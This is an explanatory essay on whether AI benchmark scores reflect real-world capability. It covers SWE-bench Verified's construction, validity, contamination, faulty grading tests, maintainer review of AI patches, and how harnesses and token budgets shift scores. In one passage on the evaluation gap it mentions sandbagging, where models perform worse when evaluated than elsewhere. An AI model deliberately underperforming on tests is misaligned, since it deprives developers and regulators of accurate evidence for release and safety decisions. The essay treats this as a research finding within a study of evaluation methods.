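# Can evaluations capture an AI model's real-world capability? Test scores, real-world evidence and decisions before launch

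## What a capability score says and what people want to know

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Benchmarks have influenced the field for decades. John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) how poor results on a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from the US military's research agency helped cause a long slump in AI funding. A neural network's easy win on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, helped end the slump in 2012.

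Developers usually publish a table of scores when they launch a model. Buyers, researchers and governments read the table for different reasons, but most are interested in the model's real-world capability rather than the tests themselves. Real-world capability is what the model can achieve on the tasks that matter to them, under the conditions in which they will use it. A score is evidence of this capability, but how good that evidence is depends on how testers produced the score and what the reader intends to do with it.

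### From a bug report to a percentage

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a good example of how tasks become a score, because its makers published nearly every step. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's programmers later fixed.

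OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of such a task from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user reported that `kernS`, a function that turns a line of text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code tried to use a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report as its task statement, along with a copy of the whole library as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the programmers' solution or the tests that will grade its attempt.

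A language model only produces text, so it needs software that lets it open files and run programs. This software is called the harness, and it consists of the tools, memory, instructions and limits around a model, during a test or in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes its harness for this benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified*. A short prompt contains the bug report, a list of tools and an instruction to leave the existing tests alone. The model then takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and gets the output back before it takes the next. It may read and write up to two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with a separate and larger allowance for text that it rereads. The model's actions run in a software container with no network connection, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history so that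 the model can't look up the human fix there.

When the model submits its changes, a program runs the hidden tests. One of them feeds `(2*x)/(x-1)` to `kernS` and checks that it returns the right expression. That test fails on the old code and passes only if the bug is gone. Other tests passed before the repair and must still pass, to check that the changes didn't break something else. The program counts the task as solved if every test passes and as unsolved otherwise, without anyone reading the code.

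The score is the percentage of tasks the model solves. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. A model that solves 460 of them gets 95.0%, and each task is worth about 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes running several trials of each task, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. It also points out that this sort of test measures the harness and the model together. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly, though the models had not changed.

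### The number, the ability and the world outside

That percentage describes only how the model did on 484 tasks with one harness. Nobody directly observes the underlying ability, which is skill at repairing Python code. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues for keeping the score and the ability separate, because test questions in a model's training data or faulty answer keys can distort the score without changing the ability. Performance in use is different from both. It is how well the model does when, for example, an engineer at a bank gives it a vague complaint about private code that no outsider has seen. The effect on the world is whether the bank ends up with better or cheaper software, which depends on the bank's staff and procedures as well as on the model.

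A model's capability score can be a poor guide to how useful it is in real work. In early 2025 the best models could resolve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified unaided. At about the same time METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR's researchers, according to its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

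Inferring ability from a score depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The bar exam is a common example. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions and that exams rely heavily on what language models do best.

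Construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure, can be tested. If reasoning benchmarks measured reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measured knowledge, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) made this kind of comparison with 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed about as well across such labels as within them. The labels may be poor, or models that are good at one thing may be good at most things. Either way, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

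*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or data to show that they measured it. The paper's conclusion is too strong, because a test can rank models correctly even when its makers cannot say precisely what it measures.

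External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark's limits in this respect. Nearly half of its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Experienced engineers judged that about 90% of the fixes would take less than an hour. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, so the benchmark provides little evidence of whether a model can design a new feature. The projects are also so popular that their code was probably in the models' training data. A high score does show that a model can make small, well-specified repairs to Python code of this kind, but the engineer at the bank may need a model for other work.

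### Three decisions that rest on scores

In *Compass and certificate*, Stanford researcher Koyejo argues that people who defend benchmarks and people who attack them are often talking about different uses of the same score, either as a direction or as a guarantee. How accurate a score needs to be therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

Someone choosing between models needs a test that ranks them correctly. It matters little to a buyer whether two models would solve 80% and 70% of the company's tasks or 60% and 50%, as long as the one that scores higher on the test also does better at work. There is some evidence that rankings can hold even when scores change. Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same ranking. A buyer can also run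 a pilot before committing, which makes a misleading score less harmful.

A benchmark's ranking of models is much less informative once the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top models score so close to the attainable maximum that the test no longer separates them. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed three Anthropic models at 95.5, 95.0 and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so first and third place differ by eight tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. According to Koyejo, close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

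The buyer also has to know exactly what the testers scored. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that touch on biology or computer security, so the testing firm Vals AI used two other Claude models as fallbacks when it refused (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). The combination scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of technical work at a computer's command line. Counting every task that needed a fallback as a failure lowers the score to 79.03%. The higher score is the relevant one for a company that will use the same fallbacks, while a researcher who wants to know about Fable 5.1 alone should look at the lower score.

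A ranking is not enough to show how fast AI is advancing. That also requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal progress, and test conditions that stay the same over time. Percentages seldom provide such a scale. A rise from 40 to 50% and a rise from 85 to 95% represent the same number of extra tasks, but the tasks that remain near the top are usually the hardest, and Anthropic warns that large gains in ability can then appear as small gains in score. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post whose writer disclaims any real background in statistics, points out that slopes and turning points on a chart of scores have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units, and most have none.

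One remedy is to use a unit from outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that measured software tasks by how long they take a human professional. The length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every seven months. Another remedy is to merge many benchmarks into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Separately, test conditions need to stay the same. After the harness upgrade, Epoch AI dropped all the older results from its default chart, because a trend line through old and new results would have shown progress that came from the harness.

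Whether a model is safe to release is the hardest of these questions to settle with a score. Ranking does not help, because a model can be weaker than its rivals and still be dangerous. The developer needs to know how capable the model is in absolute terms, often relative to a capability threshold, the level at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. It also needs to know the most that the model could do with skilled users, which an ordinary test may greatly underestimate. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Relying on the lower score would mislead a developer deciding whether to release the model.

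It is hard to prove that a model cannot do something, because results change with the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A research team that misreads a benchmark loses some of its own time, as Koyejo observes, but a wrong release decision can hurt people who had no part in the testing. Unlike buyers, regulators often cannot try the system before they decide.

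### The evaluation gap, in both directions

The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. In it, Bengio and colleagues define the "evaluation gap" as follows: "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk." The definition covers both usefulness and danger, and includes what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

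They give several reasons. Many benchmarks miss the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark may not measure what matters in use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models' benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Finally, no test before release can cover every use that people will later find.

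*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on OECD.AI, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists, but it relies on the same report and so adds little independent support. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and its examples of what models cannot do have quickly become outdated. Its explanation of why tests mislead does not depend on those examples.

Bengio and colleagues mostly describe tests that overstate a model's ability, because real work is messier than a benchmark. They also note that in experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Ordinary problems with the test setup can also lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected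 "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task statements were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their answers could not be reproduced exactly. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive harness.

METR has the best measurement of a gap in the other direction, using SWE-bench Verified. It paid four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without knowing who or what had written them, and decide whether they would merge each one into the project. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had in fact accepted, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to make 100% mean doing as well as those human patches. Even after this adjustment, approval averaged about 24 points below the automatic score, and the maintainers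 would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found signs that approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that result is shaky and mostly disappears if one counts only the models that led the field when they were released.

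METR does not treat the 24-point shortfall as a fixed limit on the models, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally hear the maintainer's objections and try again. The study did not measure how the same models would have done after one round of comments. The benchmark score still greatly overestimated the share of patches a maintainer would accept unchanged.

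## How the choice and grading of tasks can make scores too high

Building a benchmark means turning a loose idea such as "good at software engineering" into a number. *The Benchmark Trap* borrows a description of this process from Hanna Wallach and colleagues. It starts with a broad concept that means different things to different people. An engineer who asks about a model's mathematical ability wants to know whether it will be accurate in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with the human mind. The benchmark's makers therefore have to choose a precise definition for one purpose and build a test to fit it.

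For SWE-bench Verified, the broad concept is skill at software engineering, and the working definition is roughly "repairs a reported bug in an open-source Python project without breaking anything else". The test consists of 500 tasks with hidden tests, and the score is the percentage solved. The definition leaves out most of what software engineers do. The hidden tests may not fit the definition, because they require something the bug report never mentioned or miss a mistake that a programmer would notice. The percentage can also be too high because the answers were in the model's training data. Finally, a reader who takes the percentage as a measure of software engineering in general ignores the limits of the definition.

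### What benchmark papers report about themselves

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers take these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to 522. From those, 29 specialists kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A reviewer then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the evidence linking the score to the ability.

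About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, so the lack of agreed definitions mentioned earlier is mostly because definitions are contested rather than missing. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

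About 43% of the benchmarks also reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 38% drew on human exams and similar sources. To show why this is a problem, Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

These percentages describe what papers reported and don't measure how far any score is from the truth. Coding the papers also took a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It is good evidence that researchers often skip validation, but finding out how that affects scores requires examining particular benchmarks.

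### Tasks that a program can grade

Benchmark makers like tasks that a program can grade because the grading is fast, cheap and repeatable. But a lot of professional work can't be graded by a program. For example, it is hard to write a program that checks whether documentation is clear, so coding benchmarks usually don't test documentation.

Training may make this worse. Developers now train models partly on problems where a program can check the answer and reward success. METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out that models may then become especially good at the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and less good at everything else.

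METR looked for such a gap on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours each on average. METR gave them to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent passed the human programmers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found that the projects couldn't use any of them without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test.

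The submissions failed mostly on things the tests did not cover. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. One of the four also got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing submission up to standard, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. So the agent had done useful work, but calling the tasks "solved" would greatly overstate how much.

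There were only four submissions, and METR's staff judged them rather than the projects' own programmers. Both projects have unusually high standards, so a small company with a throwaway script might have accepted some of the same code. METR also had not tried hard to get the best performance out of the model.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A test can also fail to measure even the narrow ability its makers intended. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

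The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, a programmer has to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The hidden tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the tests cover all three bugs that the human fix dealt with. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

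The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because models struggled with them, so they would be expected to have more bad tests than the rest of the benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Tests like these make scores too low, because they fail correct work. They raise scores only when a model has already learned what the tests require, which can happen if its training data included the task, the fix or the project's later history. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI first noticed it when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task statement did not clearly specify. The model wrote in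 its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had apparently learned about the real fix from the project's published history.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models from different companies about each task for up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix from only a task's identifier, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recited a programmer's comment word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, since a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not use it when repairing the code.

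Testing models on new questions gives a better idea of how much contamination raises scores. Bean and colleagues note that scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school mathematics problems, dropped significantly when researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised its scores over time.

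Outsiders can rarely check what data a developer trained a model on. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that the public learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers of the score had to trust that it hadn't.

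### What a score above 90% means

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, from May 2026, compares this score with OpenAI's audit. If no model can fairly solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score is 83.6%, which means solving all 418 of the others. A model that scores 93.9% has solved about 470 tasks, so more than 50 of them must be faulty ones.

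Anthropic says memorisation is not a primary explanation for the improvement. It had an AI judge estimate how likely it was that the model had memorised each solution. Critics doubt that this settles the matter. The post cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which an imperfect judge of this sort consistently mistook memorisation for real improvement. It also notes that the judge's median estimate was higher for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified (42% against 35%, read off a chart), even though SWE-bench Pro is newer and was designed to resist contamination. Either the newer benchmark is more contaminated than people thought or the estimates are unreliable.

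A model could score above 83.6% without remembering any answers. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very good guess might solve some of them. For example, a model that has studied a project's naming habits might well call its function `get_annotation`. But points above 83.6% mostly measure whether a model met unstated requirements, by memory or by guesswork. They are weak evidence that it has become better at fixing clearly described bugs.

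The same faults distorted measurements of progress. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9%, although models were quickly becoming more useful to programmers. Mythos Preview then scored ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend line. Across many other good benchmarks, it was a month or two ahead, according to the post. SWE-bench Verified probably exaggerated both the slowdown and the jump that followed.

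Moving to a new benchmark did not solve the problem for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults directly inflate scores. Human reviewers found that in 9.4% of the tasks, the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. An AI-assisted review found this problem in 4.1%.

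### Work that passes the tests and fails review

Even a test without such faults may set a lower standard than the people who maintain the code. In the METR (2026) study described earlier, maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. They also rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, so their strictness may explain some of the rejections.

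METR also asked the maintainers how far each patch had got towards something they could accept. About 85% of the human patches scored 80% or more. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models' results were still roughly half their automatic scores, so fussiness about final details can't explain most of the gap. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. But the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run on new code.

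METR's results are compatible with OpenAI's audit, although METR found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid work. The maintainers looked at some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found only one report where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI found dozens of tasks with tests that could do so, but it had searched among the tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's check was small. Whether it matters more that tests reject valid work or accept bad work depends on the model. Wrong rejections matter less for a weak model, which fails most of the hard tasks anyway, than for a model that has mainly the faulty tasks left to solve.

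The maintainers' reviews also showed differences between models that the tests missed. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the study's 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. That difference would matter to a team that has to maintain the code for years.

### Twenty-eight disappointments

Software has unusually many automatic tests, but similar problems occur in other fields. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which good results on a standard measure hid a failure in use, and identifies three kinds of failure.

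"Proxy displacement" means substituting an easy measure for the thing people want. In one study of GitHub's Copilot assistant, about 40% of the code completions contained a known type of security weakness, which a test of whether the code works would not reveal. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. For example, mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak. "Distributional concealment" occurs when a good average hides bad results for some group. A widely used American algorithm used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of patients' medical need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score.

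These cases show that each kind of failure happens and how it comes about, so they are a useful checklist for anyone planning to deploy a system. They can't show how often each kind happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they chose the cases or count the systems that scored well and then worked well. Their claim that the gap is "systematic" therefore goes beyond their evidence. Many of the cases also have little to do with language models, such as a criminal-sentencing score, a hospital's sepsis alarm and heart monitors in intensive care. A few describe a plausible but unmeasured harm, such as AI-written summaries weakening students' memory.

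Mondal and Bhardwaj instead want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as a person's capability after using a system minus their capability before. They accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking progress quickly when the stakes are low. Their best argument against relying on better benchmarks alone is that making a benchmark harder will never turn a measure of cost into a measure of need.

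### When the ranking survives

The history of machine learning suggests that benchmarks are useful despite these problems. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. He defends them on the grounds that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their absolute scores are wrong.

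The classic support for this view is the ImageNet experiment described earlier, in which accuracy fell on a new test set but the order of the models barely changed. If a benchmark's faults affect every model alike, they change all the scores but not the order. For example, if no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved 80% of the other 418 would score about 67%, and one that solved 76% would score about 64%. Both scores would be too low, but the better model would still be ahead.

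Now suppose the weaker model has seen the answers to 40 of the faulty tasks. Its score rises to about 72% and it overtakes the better one. Rankings are reliable only if the distortion is similar for all the models, or at least smaller than the real differences between them. It was reasonable to assume similar distortion for ImageNet, where models mostly learned from the same published training images. That assumption is much less reasonable for language models, whose developers choose their own training data and rarely disclose it. When the leading models are nearly tied, even a small difference in contamination can change their order.

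### Estimating validity from the scores

Some researchers try to measure validity statistically. Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks together can reveal an ability that no single one measures well, much as psychologists infer a personality trait from many survey answers. With language models, however, this method tends to pick up the model's size, because large models do better at almost everything. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some measurement error. This model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method based on size and performance.

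*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses statistics to find benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to. One example is BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias. Its ranking of 53 models resembled the rankings from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks, so it may largely measure reasoning. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. The study also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

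Such methods can expose a bad label or an odd benchmark, but combining many benchmarks only cancels out errors that point in different directions. It can't correct an error that they share, and most of them favor tasks that a program can grade. Detecting the gap that METR's maintainers found took people who knew the work and were willing to read the code. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* could not have revealed that gap, because its data left out every benchmark that needs human graders or more than one exchange with the model.

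## How test conditions can make scores too low

Most of the faults described so far make a model look better than it is, but test conditions often make it look worse. A tester chooses the model's instructions and tools, how many attempts it gets, how long it may work and what information it can retain. A poor choice can make a model fail at something it does easily in a better setup. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. GPT-4's tenfold increase on the smaller SWE-bench, mentioned earlier, came from a better harness.

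How much elicitation is enough depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer can test a model roughly the way the buyer's employees will use it, while a developer checking for dangerous capabilities needs to get close to the model's best performance. A published score reflects one choice of test conditions, and readers often can't tell what those conditions were.

### A score for every budget

The inference budget is the computation, tokens or money that a model may spend on one task, and it is the easiest of these conditions to put a number on. Let S(b) be the score a model gets with budget b. A benchmark result is then one point on a curve, at whatever b the testers picked. Here is an invented example, in which two models attempt the same 100 tasks:

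| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 40% |
| 10 million tokens | 46% | 55% |
| 100 million tokens | 48% | 70% |

A is close to its limit, while B was running out of tokens on tasks it could have solved, but the first row alone makes them look equally good. A low budget can also put models in the wrong order, as *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out. If A had scored 42% in the first row, it would have looked like the better model.

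METR (2026), in a July note on ways to measure ability, considers a plain score good enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but not if the score keeps climbing. How much the budget matters also depends on what the tasks are worth. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and every attempt uses its whole budget. Model B then solves 40 tasks for $100 or 70 tasks for $10,000, so the 30 extra solutions cost $330 each. A company with routine paperwork would be right to stop at the first row and treat the models as tied, but a criminal looking for a way into a bank's computers might pay for the last row.

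### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

Sometimes a better setup raises the score and lowers the cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, but its official score on these games was 7.8%.

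OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model began to lose its past moves too.

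OpenAI changed both. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next, a setting it calls retained reasoning, and turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

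OpenAI tested its own model and didn't give a separate score for each setting. The result also doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken its main rival. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, while the official leaderboard uses games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

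ARC Prize later confirmed the effect with a newer model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's context settings. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at "low" reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while with OpenAI's settings the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort level.

ARC Prize still defends using a common harness because, if every company's model plays through the same minimal interface, a difference in score can't come from one company's better software. The standard harness also provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model carry notes forward. Deciding what to write down is part of the challenge, and ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to do it.

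The argument is good, but a common harness isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes it will lower their scores more than those of a model trained to rely on written notes. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can switch on, if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. As with Claude Fable 5.1's fallbacks, the right score is the one for the setup the reader cares about.

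### Twenty times as many tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised agents' token budgets well above the usual level and recorded how their results changed. The study, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), covers cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

The effect was large in cybersecurity. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking exercises took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. AISI also has a longer exercise, *The Last Ones*, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

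AISI measures progress on the short exercises by the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The leading models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the same models had a horizon of roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

A token cap can make scores too low because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this is mostly because bigger jobs take more work, as they do for people, which is different from using more tokens on the same job to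 get a better result. On this view, a low cap is like a short deadline. If *The Last Ones* takes at least 30 million tokens, stopping a model at 2.5 million is like stopping the human expert after less than two hours.

The token budget also affected the apparent rate of progress, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by about 38%. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months.

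More tokens don't help everywhere. In the technical paper behind much of this work, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared scores at the largest budget that testers usually allow with scores at a higher one. They averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
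|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two coding benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's page reports a gain of about 25% on coding tasks when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which is consistent with this. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within 16,000 tokens, probably because a model answering a medical question has no good way to check its work. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

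These high-budget scores can also overstate a model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was right. This feedback nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Even in the runs without feedback, they counted a task as solved if any answer was correct, although a person using the model wouldn't know which one to trust. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. The higher scores are therefore most relevant to people who can easily check answers, such as a programmer with a good set of tests or a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked.

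### Plotting scores against computation

Noam Brown, an AI researcher, proposed a general remedy in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. He wants evaluators to plot performance against the computation a model used, instead of reporting a single score. He also wants developers' policies on dangerous capabilities to account for realistic uses that involve large amounts of computation.

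If the curve in such a plot is still rising where the test stopped, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the curve has flattened by then, more tokens won't help in that setup, although a better harness might.

Evaluators can draw the curve without running a separate test at each budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt at a high budget and noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its solution. If run i solved its task after kᵢ tokens, then S(b) is the share of runs in which kᵢ is at most b. But METR points out that a model may work differently if it knows its budget in advance, just as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

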